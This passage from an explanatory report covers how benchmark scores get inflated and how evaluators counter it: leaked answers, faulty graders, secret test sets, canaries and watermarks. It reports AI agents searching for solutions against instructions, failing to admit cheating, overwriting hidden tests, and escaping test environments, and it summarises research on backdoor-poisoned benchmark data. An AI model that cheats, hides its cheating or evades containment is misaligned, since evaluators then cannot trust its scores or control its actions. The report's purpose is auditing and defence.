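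It is harder to say how much this raised the scores. Wang and colleagues estimate an increase of up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall accuracy, 24.8%, and its accuracy on questions for which the search found no benchmark-related sites, 20.8%. But the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add about two percentage points at most. The two groups of questions probably also differed in difficulty. On MedMCQA, by contrast, accuracy was higher where the search found no such sites (90.2%) than where it did (86.1%).

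### Answers left in the test environment

An agent without web access may still find the answer in the files it receives. CAISI discovered that someone had accidentally left the solution to one security task in a configuration file and agents had found it. Programming benchmarks have a more systematic problem, because a project's version history can include the later fix if it is copied carelessly.

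Models seemed to have memorised less of SWE-bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified. But in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found later project history in SWE-bench Pro's public test environments. When they removed this history, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.3 points, while other models scored about the same. So even when models have memorised little of a benchmark, they may still be able to find answers during the test.

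A similar mistake affected SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the software that prepared the environments removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. After a full clean-up, none of the eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.

### An audit of 22 models

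Cybench is a benchmark of challenges from hacking competitions. The agent has to exploit a weakness in a system to obtain a hidden string, called a flag. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards, so an agent that can search the web can find the method or the flag itself.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 of these tasks, all with web search. Each model tried every task once under each of three sets of instructions. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard version told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or solution online or in the test's own files. The severe version listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

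This produced 1,518 transcripts. An LLM judge read each one, and a program searched it for suspicious terms and actions. The judge reconsidered cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled those that remained. Models were allowed to look up a general technique but not to search for the particular challenge. The researchers excluded one model's 23 runs under the standard instructions because it stopped without doing anything in most of them.

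| Instructions | Runs with signs of cheating | Tasks passed | Passed without signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Under the baseline instructions, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Nearly all of the cheating was web search, so these passes are poor evidence of hacking skill. They don't show that the models disobeyed, because no one had told them not to search.

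Kouremetis and colleagues describe the 15-point gap between the two pass rates as inflation due entirely to cheating. This probably overstates how far the scores exceeded the models' ability, because a model that looks up a solution might have solved the task without it. GPT-5.4, for example, passed ten tasks at baseline, only two of them honestly, which the researchers count as fivefold inflation. Under the standard instructions it passed eleven, nine of them honestly. Across all models, the honest pass rate rose to about 35% when the instructions prohibited cheating. Compared with that, the baseline score of 41.5% was six or seven points too high.

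The instructions reduced cheating but did not stop it. Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe version, and in seven runs a model mentioned the rule before breaking it. The severe wording may also have discouraged some legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8 had no cheated passes under either warning, but its honest passes fell from 20 under the standard version to 14 under the severe one. Because each model tried each task only once, the researchers advise against drawing conclusions from differences of four tasks or fewer.

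They also suggest that warnings pushed some models from web search towards looking for answers in the test environment, but the evidence is thin. As the instructions became stricter, the number of runs with this behaviour rose from 15 to 29 and then fell to 20, and 12 of the 29 came from Google's two models.

### Why earlier audits found less cheating

CAISI had found successful cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench logs. A later study by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, while the rates from the later study and the new audit are shares of successful runs. The new audit's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all baseline runs, still about 50 times CAISI's figure.

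Part of the difference comes from what each audit counted. CAISI counted runs in which cheating led to the solution, while Kouremetis and colleagues marked a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the challenge, even if the search didn't help. Their agents also had dedicated search tools, whereas CAISI found agents searching through their coding tools. Kouremetis and colleagues also tested newer models. In CAISI's logs, only o3 and GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks with solutions from the web, and most of the other models were older or weaker. No one has applied both counting methods to the same transcripts, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

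The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its agents explicit rules and counts failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its security tasks. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the 22-model audit, the same model showed signs of cheating in 56.5% of baseline runs, 30.4% under the standard instructions and 8.7% under the severe ones. AISI's 14.1% falls between the standard and severe results, which suggests that the rules an evaluator sets account for much of the variation. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found that more capable models cheated more.

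### Removing answers and protecting the grader

The most reliable way to stop an agent from finding an answer is to remove the answer from the environment. For a programming task, that means deleting everything added to the project after the task's starting point. *SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark about the history of software projects, uses later records to work out the correct answers, but in a separate environment. The agent gets a copy of the project that ends at a set date, and it can study everything before that date.

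*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a cruder rule that forbids the usual commands for viewing project history. Where the researchers couldn't disable these commands, they searched the transcripts afterwards and changed a pass to a failure if the agent had used them. The rule also penalises an agent that reads old changes to understand the code, as a human programmer would.

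Restricting network access has drawbacks too. The same researchers turned off web retrieval, although some task descriptions link to pages or images that the agent might need. Cutting the connection entirely can be difficult when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the agent's software has to contact the model. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) keeps its answers out of the agent's files but acknowledges that the agent could still reach the network for this reason. An evaluator can allow that one connection and block the rest. Even isolation can fail. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems.

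A benchmark that tests web search needs the web. Evaluators can block sites known to contain answers, but new copies may appear elsewhere. They can also limit results by date. However, *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) finds search engines' date filters too unreliable for testing whether models can forecast past events. It recommends using a stored copy of the web from a known date or stronger safeguards on retrieval. A stored copy also lets every model search the same pages, but it can't be used to test how well an agent finds current information.

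To prevent tampering, a benchmark should keep its grader where the agent can't reach it. The SWE-bench family of benchmarks saves the agent's changes and applies them to a fresh copy of the project in a separate environment, where the tests run. Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, grades the work in the environment where the agent did it, so interference there could affect the result. Separation protects the grader's files, but an agent that writes code to satisfy only the tests will still pass.

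Instructions not to cheat take almost no effort to add, and they clarify what the test allows. But Angulo and colleagues do not accept them as a control, because they work only if the system being tested follows them.

### Reading transcripts and counting honest passes

Evaluators can't anticipate every leak, so they also need to read what the agent did. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it gave each one to several language models, along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each model rated its confidence, from 1 to 10, that the agent had cheated, and CAISI counted a case as cheating if the average was at least 5. People then checked all the successful cheating that CAISI reported.

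Automated reviewers miss evidence, especially in long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues added their keyword search because the LLM judge overlooked it in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. They didn't measure the accuracy of the finished procedure, so their counts could be too low or too high.

Models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked them, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, which slows its work. But a transcript is weaker evidence if the agent may have escaped its environment, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to monitor the environment's boundary separately.

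When reviewers find that a model passed a question by cheating, the evaluator has to decide how to score it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two approaches. On HLE, Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. On BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that require web research, a better detection procedure flagged 11 unintended solutions by a group of cooperating agents. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The agents answered eight of them correctly, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

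Running the questions again gives a better estimate of ability than counting those passes as failures, because a model that found the answer might also have been able to work it out. Rerunning takes more computation, and it works only if the evaluator has found and closed the leak. When that isn't possible, Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the honest pass rate, which counts only passes achieved without cheating, beside the ordinary one. Four of the seven developers in their audit test their models' hacking skills, and none of the four reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic had described Cybench as "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task. In the audit's baseline runs, the same model passed 20 of the 23 tasks, 15 of them without cheating.

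## Faults and hidden interests in the benchmarks themselves

A benchmark can mislead people even when every developer behaves well. Its makers may get some answers wrong or depend on money from a company whose models they test. They could also use the benchmark to attack models that developers train with it.

### An audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of those tasks.

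An automated filter analyzed each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had these reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents examined each task several times inside the original software project, where they could run the tests and check whether the surrounding code made up for a vague description. A researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers assessed each task and formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis.

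The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the figures leave out any faults the filter missed.

Many of the broken tasks, like those in SWE-bench Verified, have tests that enforce details missing from the description. Some tests contradict the description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the library catalogue OpenLibrary in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two. Other tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. According to OpenAI, these faults arise because programmers wrote the tests to verify one particular change, often after long discussions that the model isn't shown.

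OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and named no replacement. It had an interest in the outcome, because its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on the benchmark in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. But two months earlier, VentureBeat had reported an audit by Datacurve in which the benchmark's graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts reviewed. Datacurve also had an interest, because it sells a rival benchmark.

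### The highest score that honest work can reach

If the tests for a share *f* of the tasks reject correct work, a perfect programmer who knows only the task description can score at most 1 − *f*. If *f* is 30%, that limit is 70%, so skill alone can't explain a score of 80.3%.

The true ceiling for SWE-Bench Pro is a little higher, because some of the flagged tasks have tests that check too little, which makes them easier. The agent review put 4.1% of all tasks mainly in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Without them, 23.3% or 24.7% of tasks reject correct work, so the ceiling is 75% to 77%. The top score was still about four or five points above that.

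Even that understates the problem, because it assumes that the model solved every other task. If it solved 85% of them, then with a ceiling of 76% its honest score would be about 65%. The other 15 points or so would have to come from tasks that a correct solution should fail.

Models may have earned these points with fixes they had memorised or found in the test environment. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, declined to treat its own model's standard score as reliable because the score "mixed coding ability with access to known fixes". But a model may also have legitimately guessed an unstated requirement from the project's conventions, or the reviewers may have been too strict about some tasks.

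Scores have kept rising since the audit. The software company Morph lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, at least 13 points above the ceiling. The best result in Scale AI's own standardised runs was 61.5%, though for a different model.

### An agent that does nothing

A faulty grader can also pass an agent that has done no work. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. An agent should recognise this and leave the booking alone, but the grader checks only that the booking records are unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty response also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this agent would score 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built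 on GPT-4o. In another 2% of the tasks, the grader looks for the right text anywhere in the reply, so an agent could pass by copying out the whole database.

The group compiled an Agentic Benchmark Checklist from such cases. It covers task validity (an agent can succeed at a task only if it has the skill in question) and outcome validity (a passing grade means that the agent succeeded). τ-bench fails on task validity because an agent can pass tasks by doing nothing, which takes no knowledge of airline rules. Of ten popular benchmarks the group assessed, seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

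The errors were often large. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests without knowing the password that protected them, and score 100% without solving anything. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied its test inputs too little and overstated the rate of correct solutions by about 31 points. OSWorld, a test of computer use, understated one agent's score on its browser tasks by 28 points because websites had changed since its release and broken 13 of the 46 tasks.

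Faulty grading can also put models in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues cite work which found that incorrect fixes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, making 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

The checklist recommends running a program that knows the solution, to prove that each task can be passed, and investigating odd results from trial runs. The group tried this on CVE-Bench, the security benchmark. Agents kept succeeding at one type of attack, which led the group to a shortcut through the test network. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points. For another type of attack, the grader had accepted any database log that contained a certain command, even if the command had not run, which inflated results by 32.5 points.

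### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, kept the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark off the web but gave most of them to OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it was testing. The benchmark launched in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that more than 60 mathematicians had contributed to hundreds of original problems, and that no model tested could solve more than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a model that had scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support.

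Many of the mathematicians had not known about this. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an Epoch AI contractor complained that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided even emailing about the problems because they assumed only Epoch AI would use them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing and would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models, but could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

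Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in a reply to the post and wrote that the organisation should have negotiated harder. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so consistently. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, personally believed the o3 score but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

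There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Even without training on them, though, a developer that has the problems can test many versions of a model on them and continue with whichever scores best, which its competitors can't do. McAleese's statement rules this out, but the verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, does not. One of the contributing mathematicians asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept to such an agreement, and nobody in the discussion had a good answer.

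### Errors in 42% of the problems

FrontierMath also had far more errors than its makers had thought. At launch, mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI released a second version in June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

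Wrong reference answers limit the score a model can get, as overly strict tests do. If a third of the answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left the rankings broadly similar. This fits Hardt's argument that a ranking can hold despite errors in the scores. The uncorrected scores were still a poor guide to how close AI was to research-level mathematics.

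### Training data with a hidden behaviour

Someone could also publish a benchmark to harm the models that developers train with it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, study how an attacker might do this by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. The attacker mixes examples of the trigger and the unwanted behaviour into otherwise useful data, and the developer doesn't know which examples they are.

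An ordinary backdoor attack tries to leave the model's normal performance unchanged, which helps hide the attack but gives a developer no reason to choose the poisoned data. BenchDoor data must also raise a benchmark score. Developers already look for data that raises scores, and test items sometimes get into training data too.

The attacker might therefore control a training set, a benchmark's test set, or both. Wu and colleagues tried five scenarios with two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks. In one task, the hidden behaviour was labelling any text about AI as negative. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, by between 2 and 53 points. On new inputs that contained the trigger, the models showed the hidden behaviour 82% to 100% of the time.

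The largest gains are the least surprising, because they came when the developer trained on the test items or the attacker had built a shared cue into the training and test data. The scenario with an honest benchmark is more worrying. The attacker supplied only a separate training set, so the developer broke no rule and the test was clean, yet scores still rose by 2 to 37 points and the attack succeeded at least 91% of the time. When the poison was in the test set, the usual precautions did not prevent the attack. It still worked at least 90% of the time after a language model had reworded the items and a filter had removed those too similar to the originals.

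Wu and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves and ran each combination once, so the results do not show how a large commercial model would respond after much longer training on mixed data. A variant that trained models on preferences between answers succeeded at most 30% of the time. The researchers also did not test whether developers would adopt the data. For two of the tasks, they measured the gain against a model with no extra training. A clean practice set might have raised the score just as much, in which case a developer who compared the two datasets would have no reason to prefer the poisoned one.

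Two existing filters, which flag text that is unusually hard for a model to predict, caught very few of the poisoned examples. Those examples tended to be unusually easy to predict, so a filter that flagged unusually predictable text might do better.

### What outsiders can check when the items are secret

Outsiders can look for faulty answers only in the items they can read. OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, but the rest of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks, by Scale AI's count, are private. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems are public, so hardly anyone outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have discovered how many were wrong.

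Someone who can submit models to a secret test can still look for faults in its grader by submitting an agent that does nothing. That agent should score close to zero, and a much higher score would expose a fault like the one in τ-bench. Wrong reference answers are harder to notice from outside because they only make the test look difficult.

An independent run can also check a developer's reported score, but it may not explain why the two scores differ. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported its o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems with a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems, but did not know enough about OpenAI's methods to tell.

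The 50 withheld solutions allow a more direct test for memorised answers, since a model that had learned the other 250 should do worse on these. But with only 50 problems in the withheld set, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 points between the two groups for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems. OpenAI also has the text of the 50 problems, so it could in principle work out the answers itself.

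A model that had learned the original answer key would sometimes repeat the key's errors, and it would lose points once they were corrected. Epoch AI has both versions of the key, so it could also check whether OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers more often than models from companies that never had access.

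## Keeping test items and answers secret

FrontierMath depended on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on its problems. Other methods of keeping a test secret also depend on trust, whether in every developer who collects web text, the organisation that holds the questions, or the manufacturer of a computer chip.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique code that benchmark authors put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. Auditors can prompt a finished model for the code, which is too long to guess, so a model that outputs it correctly must have been trained on text that contains it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has a canary in each task. Some later benchmarks included BIG-bench's code in their own canaries, so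 that developers who filtered out BIG-bench would also filter out those benchmarks.

Canaries protect a test only if developers filter for them, and some evidently don't. The LessWrong post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have reproduced the BIG-bench code, as have Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 more recently. This shows that the developers failed to remove every document containing the code, though it doesn't prove that the models trained on BIG-bench questions, since people also quote the code in discussions of AI testing.

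Google does this deliberately. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company searches its training data for the benchmark questions themselves, which catches questions copied without the code. The post objects that this misses benchmarks Google hasn't thought of, blog posts in which a model reasons through test problems, and experts' discussions of a particular answer. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the search should catch the last two, but would have preferred to use both methods. Using both seems right, because searching for a known code takes little compute. The Claude case is harder to explain, since, according to the post, Anthropic's public statements imply that it does filter for canaries.

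Many popular tests have no canary. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU among them. Adding one now would not mark the copies already circulating.

### Encrypted files and licences

Unlike a canary, encryption makes the questions unreadable to web crawlers. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) proposes putting test data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it, so that researchers can open the file in seconds. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack files automatically. The paper also recommends a licence that forbids distributing altered versions, so that nobody reposts the questions unencrypted.

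This assumes that nobody wants to cheat, as the group acknowledges. A dishonest developer can use the password, and an agent with web access and a command line could download and decrypt the answers during a test. One careless user can also undo the protection for everyone, as happened when people uploaded unrestricted copies of Humanity's Last Exam.

*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, requires users to accept its conditions before they get access. Its harness keeps the solutions encrypted on disk and decrypts them only in memory.

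### Questions sent to a company's servers

Encryption can't protect test items that evaluators send in readable form to a company whose model answers or grades them. Jacovi and colleagues assume that sending an item even once compromises it for all of that company's future models, unless the company guarantees not to train on it. They urge researchers to refuse to test a company's models without this guarantee.

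In March 2023, OpenAI began promising not to train on data sent through its API, though the promise didn't cover ChatGPT. *QuArch* requires that LLM judges either run on the evaluator's own machines or come with a similar guarantee. Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps its promise, and a promise not to train on the questions doesn't necessarily stop employees from reading them. If the model is open, an evaluator can avoid the problem by downloading it and running it offline.

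### Private answers and private questions

Some benchmarks publish their questions but keep the answers secret. Participants submit their models' responses, and the organisers return a score. Someone can still work out the answers from the questions. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a developer might even accidentally do this by paying people to answer questions without realising they come from a benchmark.

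Researchers also tend to avoid the extra work of submitting. Jacovi and colleagues randomly picked five datasets with leaderboards from one institute's website. They found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose creators had cited the dataset but used its development set, a practice portion with public answers, instead of submitting to the leaderboard.

A fully private test set keeps the questions off the web too. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests grammar and translation in several languages, publishes its methods and a few sample items that were never part of the test. Users have to trust the keeper to write sound questions, treat developers equally and prevent leaks.

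A private test set can provide a clean score when the public one no longer does. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The card had stated that the model trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, but the model had also trained on the public test set. Anthropic replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on a "semi-private" set that it had not used in training.

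The protection weakens with use, because every test of a commercial model exposes the questions to another company. *M-GATE* doesn't rotate its items and acknowledges this as a remaining risk. Each score also reveals a little about the answers, a leak that the Ladder algorithm limits. M-GATE offers to work with developers to test their unreleased models. Unless the keeper limits the number of versions tested or publishes all the results, a developer could test several versions and release the one that scored highest by luck, as on Chatbot Arena.

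### Hiding the test and the model from each other

A benchmark's keeper may not want to show a developer the questions, and the developer may not want to hand over the model. Chen and colleagues mention a system called TRUCE that aims to keep both confidential.

In confidential computing, a processor has a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The model's developer sends the model and the test's keeper sends the test, both encrypted. The processor decrypts them inside the sealed area, runs the test and releases the score. Beforehand, each side can check a signed statement from the chip about which program it is running. Both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer, since a flaw in the chip could expose the model and the test.

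Secure multi-party computation works without a sealed chip by splitting each secret number into random-looking shares held by different parties. For instance, 7 could become 52 and −45, and neither share reveals the 7. The parties calculate with their shares and combine only the final results. They must trust each other not to pool the shares earlier. The calculations are also much slower, because multiplying two secret numbers takes extra steps and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word.

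If only the score is released, nobody can read the transcripts, so evaluators would miss a wrong reference answer or an agent that had tampered with the grader. Releasing the transcripts would make these problems easier to find but would reveal the questions.

### An answer key with a known ceiling

Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2025 that authors publish both the questions and a partly random answer key. Each item has several valid answers, but the key accepts only one. The gas question could become: "The pressure starts at 100 kilopascals. Work out the final pressure, then add either 1 or 2." Both 201 and 202 are valid, and the author tosses a coin to decide which one counts.

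A model that can solve the gas questions has an expected score of 50%, because each item has two valid answers and the author chose at random which one to put in the key. This holds even if the model always adds 1. A noticeably higher score suggests that the model was exposed to the key.

Suppose there are 400 items and a model scores 58%. At the 50% ceiling, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the score is (58 − 50)/2.5 = 3.2 standard errors above the ceiling. A perfect model without access to the key would do this well less than once in a thousand tries. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so nobody has to trust a keeper, but they must still trust that the author chose at random.

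The method is best at catching strong models. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the key and can solve a share *s* of the other items, its expected score is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*/2

A model that can solve every item reaches 58% by memorising 16% of the answer key. A model that can solve only 60% of the items would score 30% without memorised answers, and would have to memorise 40% of the key to reach 58%. Leaked answers could therefore raise its score by 20 points without taking it past the 50% ceiling.

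A developer who tries many versions can also exceed the ceiling by luck. The best of 27 perfect models would score about 55%, so the threshold for suspicion has to allow for the number of attempts.

The random key also makes models harder to tell apart. Two models that would score 80% and 90% on an ordinary test would score 40% and 45% on this one, with more random error. Separating them with the same confidence would take about eight times as many items.

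### Watermarked questions

Benchmark authors who want to keep a normal answer key can instead hide a signal in the wording of the questions. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had a language model reword each question before publication. For each new token, their program uses a secret key and the two preceding tokens to select a pseudorandom half of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, and makes the model more likely to choose them. Ordinary text is about 50% green, but one of their reworded physics questions was 73% green and still read normally.

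A model that trains on the reworded questions becomes slightly more likely to predict green tokens. To check for this, an auditor feeds the questions to the model and records its top prediction for each token. If the model hasn't trained on the questions, about half of these predictions should be green. In one experiment, a model had trained 16 times on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. The standard error is 0.23 percentage points, so this is 13 standard errors above 50%.

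The group trained models with a billion parameters on ordinary web text and mixed in three watermarked tests a varying number of times. The table shows how many points each model gained from the leaked material, with the *p*-value from the watermark test.

| Times in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3 (*p* = 0.001) | +3.1 (*p* = 0.06) | +5.1 (*p* = 0.000002) |
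| 8 | +9.5 (*p* = 0.000003) | +9.9 (*p* = 0.00003) | +10.2 (*p* < 10⁻¹²) |
| 16 | +18.2 (*p* < 10⁻¹²) | +24.9 (*p* < 10⁻¹²) | +23.5 (*p* < 10⁻¹²) |

The test therefore detected every gain of more than about four points. It was weakest on ARC-Challenge, which has the least text. As with the test for published order, the *p*-value is the probability that a clean model would produce a result at least this extreme. Sander and colleagues wrongly describe it as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean.

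Rewording can also damage the questions. Three Llama models ranked in the same order on the original and watermarked versions of ARC-Easy. But some reworded questions in the three tests no longer made sense, particularly in mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing.

The table's results come from a strong watermark. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) tested a weaker one on two benchmarks that had been in the training data four times, and it failed to detect the contamination (*p* = 0.61 and 0.13). STAMP's own method did detect it. In that method, a benchmark's creators publish one rewording of each question, keep others private, and check whether the model assigns the published one an unusually high probability.

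The watermark test also loses statistical power if the suspect model and the model that reworded the questions split text into tokens differently. A dishonest developer can evade the test by rewording the questions again or training only on the answers. Sander and colleagues intend it mainly for detecting accidental contamination. The test requires the suspect model's token predictions, but a company could run it on its own model and publish the result without releasing the model.

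### What a private test still exposes

Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set prevents only direct leaks. For example, a private test might ask whether a product review is positive or negative, even though the review is already on a shopping site next to its star rating.

Jacovi and colleagues recommend publishing the web page that each item came from, so that evaluators can discard items whose source gives away the answer. People who keep a test private can't publish the sources without revealing the items, so they have to do this check alone.

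Developers can also train on questions of the same type as the test's. Sample items help readers understand a private test, but developers can use them as templates for thousands of practice questions.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If secrecy keeps scores honest, private benchmarks might be expected to stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for such a difference in 60 benchmarks and found none. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest level that models have reached. To measure this, they compare the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

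saturation index = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the expected random error. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which the group counts as high saturation. Public and private benchmarks had similar scores, so the group concludes that hiding test data does not appear to prevent saturation.

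This is weak evidence about secrecy, because only four of the benchmarks were private. Four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all fall below the 0.7 threshold about 6% of the time, so the result would have been unclear even if none of the private ones had been highly saturated. The index also measures how close the top scores are at one moment, so it can't show whether private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

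The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop very large tests from dominating. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, therefore counts as having about 22 items. Its top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With all 500 items in the formula, the index would be 0.14, which they would class as low. When they used the full number of items for every benchmark, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little.

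A benchmark can also saturate without any leak. If every leading model has mastered school arithmetic, they will all score near 100% on a private arithmetic test. A small test may fail to separate models that differ in ability. Models can also get stuck at the same level. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, yet its top five models scored within about a point of each other, at around 79%, for an index of 0.99.

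A leak can make a benchmark look less saturated. If one developer trains on the answers and its competitors don't, its model will outscore theirs and the saturation index will fall. Testing whether secrecy prevents leaks would require a direct measure of contamination, such as comparing models' scores on the benchmark with their scores on new items.

### The cost to outside checking

Secrecy makes errors in a test harder for outsiders to find, as with FrontierMath. Chen and colleagues add that hidden answers prevent other researchers from studying where a model goes wrong. Whoever holds the answers also has to run or grade every evaluation, which is expensive if people do the grading. The leaderboard may close when the money runs out.

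*M-GATE* argues that readers can trust its scores without seeing the items because it has checked its LLM judges against professional annotators. This check is evidence that the grading is sound, but it doesn't show that the questions are good. M-GATE also describes its procedure in enough detail for another team to build a similar test, but if the second test gave different results, it would be hard to tell whether the first had errors or the new questions were just different.

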